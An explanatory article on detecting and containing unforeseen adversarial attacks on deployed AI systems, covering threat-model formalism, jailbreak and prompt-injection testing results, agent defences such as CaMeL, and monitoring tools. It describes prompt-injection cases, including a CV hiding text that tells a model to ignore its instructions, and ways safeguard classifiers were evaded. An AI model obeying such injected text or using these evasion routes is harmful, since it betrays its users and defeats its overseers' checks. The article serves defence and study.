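# Managing unforeseen adversarial attacks on AI systems after deployment

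## What makes an attack unforeseen

An unforeseen adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail in a way, or for a purpose, that its designers did not plan for when they built its defences. Attackers alter pictures so that a classifier mislabels them, reword spam until a filter lets it through, and plant instructions in web pages for AI agents (models that act through tools such as a browser or a mailbox). Developers defend against the attacks they expect and test those defences before release. Unexpected attacks turn up later, and the people who run the system then have to notice them, limit the damage and repair the defences while the system stays in use.

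Image classification offers the clearest example because researchers in that field state their assumptions as numbers. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, trained a standard neural network, ResNet-18, to sort the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it handles them correctly. The training attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255, which a person hardly notices. The trained network correctly labelled 82.83% of ordinary test images and 47.47% of images under the attack it had trained on. Its accuracy fell to 4.38% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between changing pixel values and warping the picture.

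*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced the warping attack, which moves pixels instead of changing their values directly, as earlier attacks did. Each pixel in the altered image takes its colour from a nearby point in the original, and the attacker searches for small, smooth displacements that make the classifier err. The picture looks much the same to a person, but a slight shift at a sharp edge can change a pixel's value by far more than 8 steps, so the attack produces alterations that the network was not trained on.

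### Threat models and attack spaces

A threat model is the designers' stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks along the same lines. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make its outputs wrong, extract private information or, with generative models, obtain content that the developer has restricted. Knowledge ranges from "black-box" attackers, who know little beyond the system's answers to their queries, to "white-box" attackers, who know the model's design and training data. Capabilities include sending queries, altering inputs and tampering with training data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the defence assumed an attacker who wants a wrong label and can shift every pixel value by up to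 8 steps. The attacker did want a wrong label but was not limited to those shifts.

The attack space makes the "can do" part exact. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, write it as T(x), the set of altered inputs that the attacker may put in place of an original input x. A common example is

T(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ 0.5},

the set of all images x′ whose straight-line distance from x is at most 0.5, with every pixel value counted as one coordinate. An attack space of this sort has a type (straight-line distance) and a strength (0.5).

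A defender cares about the worst that the attacker can do inside the set. Let f be the model, y the correct label and ℓ a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The worst-case loss on x is the largest value of ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in T(x). Its average over the inputs that the system meets is the adversarial risk:

L(T) = E [ max over x′ in T(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, L(T) is the share of inputs that the model mislabels under at least one allowed alteration. For the network above, the measured share was about 53% with pixel changes alone and about 96% when the attacker could also warp the image.

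Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. Researchers instead search for harmful alterations, and a better search may find worse ones, so the measured risk is closer to a lower bound than to the true figure.

### The formal definition

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal compare the attack space S, which the defender used in training, with the attack space T, which the attacker uses after release. (They call an attack space a "threat model".) The attacker is foreseen if T lies inside S. The model's risk under the real attack, L(T), then cannot exceed its risk under the training attack, L(S). The attacker is unforeseen if T strictly contains S for almost every input, so the attacker can do everything the defender trained against and more. L(T) is then at least as large as L(S), and the definition does not limit how much larger it can be.

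The gap between the real risk L(T) and the error the defender measured comes from the mismatch between the spaces, L(T) − L(S), and from sampling error, because the defender estimated L(S) from a finite set of examples. Collecting more examples reduces the sampling error but not the mismatch, so even a very large test can give a misleading estimate of the real risk.

Warping alone would not satisfy the definition, because the set of warped images does not contain the pixel changes in S. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on the union of S and the warped images. This is also realistic, because an attacker who learns a new method can still use the old ones.

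An unforeseen attack may still have no effect. Adding a recolouring attack instead of warping left the same network's accuracy unchanged at 47.47%. Whether an attack is unforeseen depends on what the defender assumed, so the damage it does has to be measured separately.

Some researchers use "unforeseen" more loosely, for any attack left out of training, even a weaker one, so it helps to check which sense a robustness claim uses. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal give the example of a defence trained on a broad attack, limited only by a perceptual measure of how different two images look. Its developers then tested it on narrower attacks that the broad one largely contained. Good results on such tests are useful, but an operator can infer little from them about an attacker with more freedom than the training attack had.

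An attack found by a cleverer search of S is not unforeseen under the strict definition either. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it, may find alterations inside S that the defender's own search missed. This will still surprise the operator, but the mistake was in how the defence was measured, and a stronger test before release could have caught it.

### The main kinds of attack

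The definition most closely fits evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Both the warped photograph and a malicious file that its writer has reworked to get past a malware detector are adversarial examples.

Poisoning corrupts the data a system learns from. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to attacks on a generator of computer-worm signatures in 2006 and on a spam filter in 2008. The formal definition excludes poisoning because it assumes that the training examples are honest samples and that the attacker can alter only what comes later.

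A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give the user something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains invisible text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

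The attack space is much harder to define for language models than for images, where a numerical limit such as 8 steps per pixel can define it. David C points out that there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an injected instruction, and nobody has a formula for the set of all texts that a persistent attacker might try. The formal definition is still a useful way to think about chatbots and agents, but operators should not expect to calculate with it.

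### Four ways to fall outside the threat model

The simplest unforeseen attack is a known attack at greater strength. When Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal raised the limit on pixel changes from 8 steps to 12, accuracy fell from 47.47% to 28.09%. The larger space strictly contains the smaller one, so the definition covers this case. It is also the easiest case for developers to test in advance, since they only have to raise the limit.

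A new type of attack, such as warping in the example above, does more harm in this experiment. The definition covers it too, provided that one takes the union of the old and new types. Newer defences still have this weakness. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) tested PUAT, a defence that learns from adversarial images made by a generative network, and reported 25.5% accuracy under small pixel changes and 1.2% under an attack that shifts colours.

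Adding a feature to an AI system can give attackers a new way in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns a browser agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. Attackers can now put instructions to the model in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and any web page, and OpenAI acknowledges that agent mode "expands the security threat surface". Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. The attacks included one on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, and one that poisoned an agent's memory, neither of which would be possible against a chatbot with no browser or memory.

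The formal definition does not easily cover a new route of attack, because T(x) contains altered versions of an input x, and a new feature changes what the input is. One could make the definition fit by redefining x as everything the model reads, including emails, and saying that the defender's space S allowed no alterations to the emails. But a team that had listed its inputs so completely would probably have noticed the route.

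The definition does not cover new attacker goals, because S and T share the same loss ℓ. Suppose that ℓ counts wrong labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, which disrupt a system's availability and require only the ability to send it queries. Such an attack can slow a service down for everyone while every label stays correct and L(T) does not change, so it would not show up in accuracy figures.

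Whether an attacker's goal is new depends on the defender's threat model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. OpenAI had already listed sending money as a possible result of an attack on its browser agent, so its threat model included theft. The same websites would be an unforeseen attack for a team that had considered only users asking for forbidden content.

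Real attacks also mix the four. OpenAI expected prompt injection long before it launched Atlas, but its automated red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) later found a new class of injection that led to a security update. Some of the strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

### What does not count

Data can change without an attacker. For example, an image model trained on summer pictures makes more errors when it snows. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats robustness to such natural variation as a separate line of research. In the formula, a natural change alters the population of inputs over which the average E is taken, while an attack alters the set over which the maximum is taken. Snow affects pictures regardless of how hard they are to classify, whereas an attacker chooses the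 changes that fool the model. The picture itself may not show which kind of change occurred, since researchers have built adversarial attacks that imitate snow and fog.

Ordinary software flaws need a different kind of repair. Vassilev and colleagues exclude from their taxonomy both design faults that cause failures when nobody is attacking and conventional cyberattacks on the platform that hosts a model. David C explains why the distinction matters in practice by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can make prompt injection harder and limit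 its effects, but David C expects they may never eliminate it, and advises against using a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Some attacks succeed because the developer knew about them and chose not to fix the weakness. In 2025 the security company FireTail showed that Google's Gemini would follow instructions written in characters invisible to a person reading an email. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google regarded this as social engineering (the manipulation of people) and therefore as the user's responsibility. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the same technique, so a defence was evidently possible. Google's decision is debatable, but better detection would not have changed it. A business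 that connected Gemini to its mail without knowing about the decision might still not foresee the attack.

### The operating cycle

After release, defenders repeat a cycle of monitoring, triage, containment, updating and checking. In a hypothetical case from OpenAI, a malicious email gets an agent to forward the user's tax documents to the attacker. Defenders first need monitoring that alerts them to the odd behaviour. David C recommends logs that may include the model's full inputs and outputs and its tool use, and suggests watching for failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries. Defenders then triage the behaviour, deciding whether it is an attack, how serious it is and what to deal with first. They contain the harm until a fix is ready, for instance by switching off automatic forwarding. Next they update the defence, as OpenAI did when it responded to a new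 class of prompt injections with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. Finally, they check that the update stops the attack without reintroducing old vulnerabilities or disrupting ordinary use.

Some preparation has to happen before release. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide that divides a system's life into design, development, deployment and operation, places runtime monitoring in the last two phases but incident response in all four. That seems right, because if nobody has the authority to switch a tool off, it is better to find out before an attack than during one.

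The exposure window is the time from the first use of an attack until an effective defence is in place. The purpose of the cycle is to keep this window short. Dai, Xiang and colleagues include quick recovery in what they call adversarial resilience, and they model the attacker's knowledge as a collection of attack spaces that can grow over time and never shrinks. An operator therefore repeats the cycle while older attacks are still in circulation. If the operator's own red team finds an attack and the fix ships before anyone else uses it, the exposure window is zero.

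## Why testing before release leaves attacks uncovered

If a developer finds and fixes an attack before release, there is no exposure window to manage, but testing cannot find every attack, for three main reasons. Nobody can list every possible attack. Attackers choose their methods after the defence is in place, and they can study it first. The system also keeps changing after release, as it gains tools, memory and new sources of data. Developers can do quite a lot about each of these problems, but more testing does not eliminate any of them.

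### Nobody can list every attack

In 2019, designers both trained and tested most defences for image classifiers on small changes to pixel values. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA to measure how well such defences handle attacks they were not trained on. They trained 48 networks against eight attacks, using photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Four of the attacks were new: adversarial fog, adversarial snow, a textured noise pattern, and a distortion of the frequencies used in JPEG compression.

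Raw accuracy is a poor way to compare attacks, because a low figure may only mean that the attack was very strong. Kang and colleagues therefore compared each network with networks that had trained on the attack in question. For an attack A at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Here Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack, and ATA is the best accuracy a standard network reached after training on that same attack. A score of 100 means the network matches that best accuracy. The benchmark's main figure is the average score over six attacks that the defence should not have trained on: the four new ones, a warping attack, and one that limits the sum of all pixel changes.

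These are the results for networks that trained on pixel changes of up to a fixed number of steps:

| Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Score against pixel changes | Average score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 steps | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 steps | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 steps | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

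Going from 4 steps to 16 made the network much better at resisting the pixel changes it had trained on and worse at resisting the other attacks. A developer who tested only on pixel changes would have seen only the improvement.

A defence can still give some protection against attacks that nobody listed in advance. In the same experiment, training on a different measure, the straight-line distance between images, raised the average score against the six other attacks from 14.0 to 50.7, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about ten points.

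An average across attacks overstates how well a defence works, because a real attacker can choose whichever attack is most effective. In their paper on resilience, Dai and colleagues cite their earlier benchmark of defences designed for several attacks at once or for unforeseen ones. The best of these defences kept 3.30% accuracy under the worst attack in the set. That figure is a few years old, but the 2026 results for the defence PUAT give no sign that the problem has gone away, since it kept 1.2% accuracy under a colour-shifting attack.

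Even known attacks on language models are hard to test exhaustively. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) catalogued 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, taken mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Attackers usually combine several, and even with strict limits on which blocks could go together, there were more than 100 million combinations. The researchers, most of them from the nonprofit FAR.AI, could test only 1,500. They drew 1,000 at random and had an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

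Suppose that none of the 1,000 random combinations works against a model. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 0.4% of all combinations could still work, which is 400,000 jailbreaks in a space of 100 million. This calculation is rough because the random draw gave each main strategy an equal share instead of treating all combinations alike, but the order of magnitude is about right. The estimate covers only combinations of techniques that were already in the catalogue.

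### The attacker moves after the defender

Dai and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as a game. The defender first chooses how to build a robust model. The attacker then chooses how to attack it and may use what they know about the defence. The defender wins if the error stays below one threshold on attacked inputs and below another on ordinary inputs.

The order matters a great deal. Let L(d, a) be the harm when defence d meets attack a. Then

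min over d of [ max over a of L(d, a) ] ≥ max over a of [ min over d of L(d, a) ]

Attacks succeed at least as often when the attacker responds to the defence as when the defender responds to the attack, and they can succeed much more often. Suppose there are two filters and two attacks, and each filter stops a different attack but lets the other through. An attack always fails if the defender knows which one is coming, but always succeeds if the attacker knows which filter is running. A developer who tunes a defence against a fixed collection of attacks and reports the result on that collection has measured something close to the case where the defender responds to the attack, whereas users of the released system are exposed to attackers who respond to the defence.

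*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Even if the original figures were accurate for the attacks tested, an operator could learn almost nothing from them about how often a determined attacker would succeed.

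Developers can look for attacks before release by having somebody play the attacker, and large developers now do this on a scale that academic papers do not match. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours (about 80 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip) of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI judged the jailbreaks by whether they let an attacker solve tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak it found barely reduced the model's capability, with 83.0% of tasks solved compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attacker at first still solved 10.0% of tasks, but this fell to 0% for the same attack after OpenAI added further defences.

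OpenAI also gave outside testers more information than a real attacker would have. Four private red-teaming organisations started work on 3 June 2026. They could read the reasoning of the model that checks conversations for harm, and they could immediately see how the safeguard classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch.

This is about as close as a developer can come before release to letting attackers adapt to its defenses, and it evidently helped, but it was not enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had similar access and also knew the exact wording of the safeguard policy. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours, even though OpenAI was improving the system in response to its reports. Some worked throughout long agent tasks, such as finding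 software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

### Two tests of the same model

A few days later, FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, and found no universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues ran their 1,500 combinations on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. They began with eight requests in each area, then tried the more successful combinations on 24, and those that remained on 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one area.

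| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

The last two cost figures come from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary of the work. They are statistical lower bounds that assume a universal jailbreak exists and the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. Claude Fable 5 had returned to the market only that month, after US restrictions on it ended, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

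The gap between the models matters to an operator choosing between them. Three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, and Timm and colleagues argue that the developers of the more vulnerable models could fix such weaknesses with defences their competitors have already described publicly.

The zeros are harder to interpret, given what AISI had found. OpenAI published AISI's findings on 9 July, before FAR.AI ran its test in the week of 13 July, so AISI did not succeed because it tested later, when attackers had had more time to learn. OpenAI may have dealt with the particular jailbreaks AISI reported by the time of FAR.AI's test, which could partly explain the zeros. But AISI had kept finding new jailbreaks after earlier improvements, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

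The methods of attack seem more important. FAR.AI used only static attacks, which do not change in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search against a live target because running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. They say that such attacks can work particularly well on the most robust models, where static ones tend to stall. AISI's testers, by contrast, could see how the defences reacted and adjust. They also tried long agent tasks, while FAR.AI sent a single message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and scored the text of the reply.

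The previous model had shown the same pattern. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in that model either. OpenAI had again updated the safeguards between the two tests, so the results are not strictly comparable, but a disagreement that occurred with both models is hard to attribute to chance.

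FAR.AI's counting rule probably leaves out some jailbreaks as well. Its automated grader agreed with human graders on 89.0% of a sample of responses, but missed 23.6% of those in which the jailbreak had worked. If the misses are spread evenly, a jailbreak that succeeds on 80% of requests would score only about 61% and would not count as universal. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that this does not change the ranking of the models. That seems right, but a count of zero does not show that a model has no jailbreaks, and $14,000 may overstate the price of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol. A skilled attacker who adapts might pay much less. AISI's work, which took hours, is some evidence of that, though AISI had privileged access.

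Newer models can still be jailbroken, and even a low success rate in testing can be a concern for a service that anyone can query repeatedly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes reports from November 2026 on how well safeguards resist jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons. The chance that a single attempt succeeds was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them against GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 76% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰). In practice they aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures, which raises their chance of success, and developers ban accounts that keep trying, which lowers it.

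### The system changes after release

Even a perfect test covers only the system that was tested, and developers replace their models. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model had at least as many as the older one in each of the other four areas. In OpenAI's own tests without the outer safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe response to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5, though it was also much less likely to refuse harmless ones. On 6 August, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the one described in *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, so FAR.AI's result from July is about a model that ChatGPT users no longer get.

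New connections to the outside world are a bigger problem, because they add places where an attacker can put text. OpenAI tests its models on known prompt injections that arrive through connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 on this test, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored a perfect 1.000. A second test uses stronger versions of the attacks, aimed at web search and function calls (requests by the model to run outside software). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910 on it, up from 0.423 for GPT-5.1. A team that looked only at the connector test would have concluded that prompt injection was solved. Both tests also use known attacks. In August OpenAI added an evaluation with GPT-Red, a model it trains to discover new attack strategies, which is a sensible response to the perfect scores on the connector test.

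An agent can also face a new attack even if the agent itself has not changed. For example, Zscaler found payment instructions hidden in websites. The attackers only had to publish new pages, and an agent that browses the web will eventually read pages that did not exist when its developer tested it.

In principle this is the easiest of the three problems to deal with, because a developer can repeat its tests whenever it adds a feature. Retesting works for the developer's own features but much less well for customers, who connect the model to their own mail, files and software in combinations that the developer never sees. Ten optional connections give 1,024 possible set-ups, and 20 give more than a million. Often only the customer can test the actual combination, and many customers have no red team. A good score on the FAR.AI leaderboard does not help them, because FAR.AI tested models without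 tools and checked only whether a user could get forbidden content out of them.

### Limiting harm from attacks nobody has described

However, a defender can limit what an attack can do without knowing what the attack is. A bank, for example, limits how much money a cashier can hand over rather than listing every trick that might fool the cashier. If the same approach works for AI systems, the attacks that testing misses are much less worrying.

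The basic rule is least privilege, an old principle of computer security that gives each program or person only the access the job requires. An assistant that summarises mail needs to read mail but not send it. If the software around the model gives it no way to send mail, no hidden instruction can make it forward the user's tax documents. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it works as well against new attacks as against known ones.

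OpenAI trains its models to ask the user for confirmation before taking risky actions on a computer, and it keeps the confirmation policy in the model's instructions, where it can change the policy quickly. But this only works if the model follows the policy, and an attack that makes the model misbehave may also make it skip the confirmation. A limit enforced outside the model, such as withholding a permission, is harder to bypass.

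An agent held to least privilege has few permissions and so cannot do much, but people want an agent that both reads and answers their mail. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system meant to allow this safely by separating the user's trusted instructions from the untrusted material the agent reads.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the latest invoice from a supplier and send it to the accountant. In CaMeL, one language model receives only this request and writes a short program that searches the mail for the invoice, looks up the accountant's address and sends the file. When the program needs something from the text of a message, such as an invoice number, a second model that has no tools extracts it. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before every action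 with consequences, the software checks this information against a security policy. If the recipient's address came from the text of an untrusted email, for example, the software can stop or ask the user.

An instruction hidden in the invoice therefore can't be carried out, because the model that plans the actions doesn't receive it and the model that reads the invoice can't act. This protection extends to wordings nobody has thought of yet, which a list of known attacks can't cover.

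On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it more expensive to run. Some of the lost tasks are hard to recover because CaMeL must write its plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. If a user asks the agent to "do whatever the email from my manager asks", the instructions are in the untrusted email, so CaMeL can't write a safe plan in advance.

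CaMeL also has gaps. Someone has to write and update the security policies, and if the policies require the user's approval too often, people start to click "yes" without reading. The separation protects the agent's actions but not the accuracy of its reports, so a malicious email can still make a summary false or supply the wrong invoice number. Information can also leak indirectly, for instance if an outsider can observe how many times the program repeats a step. Finally, CaMeL was not designed to stop a user who wants help with a cyberattack, because it treats the user as fully trusted.

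When the harm lies in the model's answer itself, taking away tools does not prevent it. Developers can still apply least privilege to people. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities for organisations and individuals it has vetted, so an anonymous attacker gains less from a jailbreak. OpenAI says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, but also interfere with some legitimate work. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

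OpenAI also argues that getting past the safeguards once achieves little, because severe harm takes many steps. A serious cyberattack with a model's help takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and if each one needs its own jailbreak, OpenAI expects the attacker's effort to grow exponentially. This holds if a single failure ends the whole attempt. If each jailbreak works 90% of the time, the chance of getting through 100 exchanges is then 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But if the attacker can retry after each failure, 100 exchanges take only about 111 tries on average, which is hardly a deterrent. The argument therefore depends on penalizing failures, for example by banning the account, and on the attacker not having a universal jailbreak. OpenAI says it concentrates on universal jailbreaks for this reason, but AISI kept finding them.

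This kind of design helps less with image classifiers and malware filters, because a wrong label is often all the attacker wants. The operator can still limit the harm a wrong label causes, for example by running an unfamiliar program in isolation even after the filter has labeled it safe.

So design answers part of the objection. It limits the damage from some unforeseen attacks, most convincingly for agents that act on a user's behalf, and much less so where the output is itself the harm. Dai and colleagues define resilience so that the defender's error may rise to a higher limit, δᵤ, when a new attack appears, but must return to the normal limit, δₖ, within a short time Δt. Good design before release can keep the harm low while the new attack is still working, but returning to normal within Δt depends on somebody noticing the attack.

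## What to monitor when the attack has no known description

Antivirus programs have long relied on signatures, which are patterns copied from known malware. An unforeseen attack has no signature, so an operator has to look for other signs of it. The attacker's inputs may differ from ordinary ones, or the system may produce something harmful. Attackers also tend to need many tries, sometimes spread over many accounts, and a successful new method changes the mix of inputs that the system receives. Software can measure these signs without a description of the attack, but each of them misses some attacks.

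### Unusual inputs

An anomaly score measures how far an input lies from the inputs that a system has handled before. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, describe a version for malware classifiers that works with many kinds of underlying model. Suppose a classifier has just labelled a new Android app as harmless. The software represents each app as a list of numbers that record features such as the permissions it requests. In its simplest form, the score takes four steps:

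1. Average the lists of all earlier apps in the harmless class. The result is the centroid, the middle of the class.
2. Measure the distance from the new app to the centroid. Call it α*.
3. Measure the distance α for each earlier harmless app in the same way, leaving that app out of the average.
4. Work out what share of the earlier apps lie at least as far out as the new one:

p = (number of earlier apps with α ≥ α*) / (number of earlier apps)

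If 20 of 1,000 earlier apps lie at least as far out as the new app, p is 0.02. A low p means the new app fits its label poorly. When p falls below a threshold for that class, the operator rejects the label and quarantines the app until an analyst examines it.

The centroid represents a whole class only crudely, and other measures are possible. For a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that vote, an operator can use the share of trees that voted for the other label. The distance formula matters less than the choice of what represents the class, because p depends only on how the apps rank. An operator can test a measure by plotting p for past predictions, with correct and incorrect ones in different colours. If the two groups overlap heavily, no threshold will separate them.

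A score that measures how unfamiliar an input is can catch a new malware family that resembles nothing in the training data, but it misses malware whose recorded features match those of harmless apps. Barbero and colleagues give the example of access to the phone's contacts, which is suspicious in a torch app but normal in a messaging app. A score based on the permission but not on the app's purpose cannot distinguish the two. Unfamiliarity scores would also flag harmless inputs, such as pictures of snow when an image model was trained on summer pictures. They are even weaker for language models, because a hidden instruction in a CV can be written in ordinary English.

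### Harmful results

Attackers usually use new jailbreaks to get the same kinds of harmful output as before. However an attacker words a request for help with a chemical weapon, the attack fails unless the answer contains that help. A defender can therefore check the answer for harmful content instead of trying to recognise the method.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, does this with Constitutional Classifiers. It trains these safeguards on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. The ones described here cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the pair cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised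 the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

That system judged inputs and outputs separately, which left it open to attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could get the model to answer in coded language, which looked harmless to a classifier that checked the answer without the question. Anthropic then built an exchange classifier, which checks the input together with each part of the answer as the model writes it.

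Red-teamers tested the old pair of classifiers and the exchange classifier by trying to extract answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack drew answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They recorded 13 in 695,000 attempts against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate fell by more than half, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust and attempts were independent, the exchange classifier would do at least this well about one time in four.

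The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair. Anthropic cut this cost with a cascade, in which a cheap check screens all traffic and an expensive one examines only what the first flags. An intermediate version used a small language model as the cheap check. The final version uses a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations, which are numbers the model already computes while generating text. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

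| System | Computing cost relative to the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small language model | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The first row describes a newer build of the old design, so its refusal rate is well below the original 0.38%. The final system would refuse about one exchange in 2,000 and add roughly 1% to the cost of running a large Claude model. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for it in more than 1,700 hours. This is encouraging, but participants in Anthropic's bounty programme also found none for the intermediate cascade, while experts outside the programme found one using automated tools.

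Offline review examines conversations afterwards, so it can use a stronger, slower model than a classifier that has to decide while the user waits. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that offline review can outperform real-time classifiers for this reason. An operator can also give the model the whole conversation and run it again over old records after learning of a new attack. Offline review cannot take back an answer that the user already has, but it can reveal that a jailbreak is in circulation.

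Checking a system's outputs against rules does little against harms the rules don't cover. It is also nearly useless for simple classifiers. When a malware filter wrongly passes a malicious file, it outputs "harmless", which is also its most common correct answer.

### Repeated queries from one user

An attacker who cannot see inside an image classifier often works by trial and error, changing a picture slightly, checking the label and repeating. The series of pictures looks strange even if no single picture does. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector for such series in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). "Stateful" means its decision depends on a stored history as well as the current input.

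The detector uses a neural network E, the similarity encoder, to turn each picture into 256 numbers. The researchers trained it so that two pictures that look alike to a person get similar numbers, even if one is slightly rotated or brighter. The system stores these numbers for each user. When a new picture x arrives, it finds the 50 most similar pictures that the same user sent earlier, x₁ to x₅₀, and averages their distances from x:

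D(x) = [ ‖E(x) − E(x₁)‖ + … + ‖E(x) − E(x₅₀)‖ ] / 50

A small D means the user has already sent at least 50 very similar pictures. If D falls below a threshold, the operator closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that a random stream of ordinary training pictures would trigger it 0.1% of the time.

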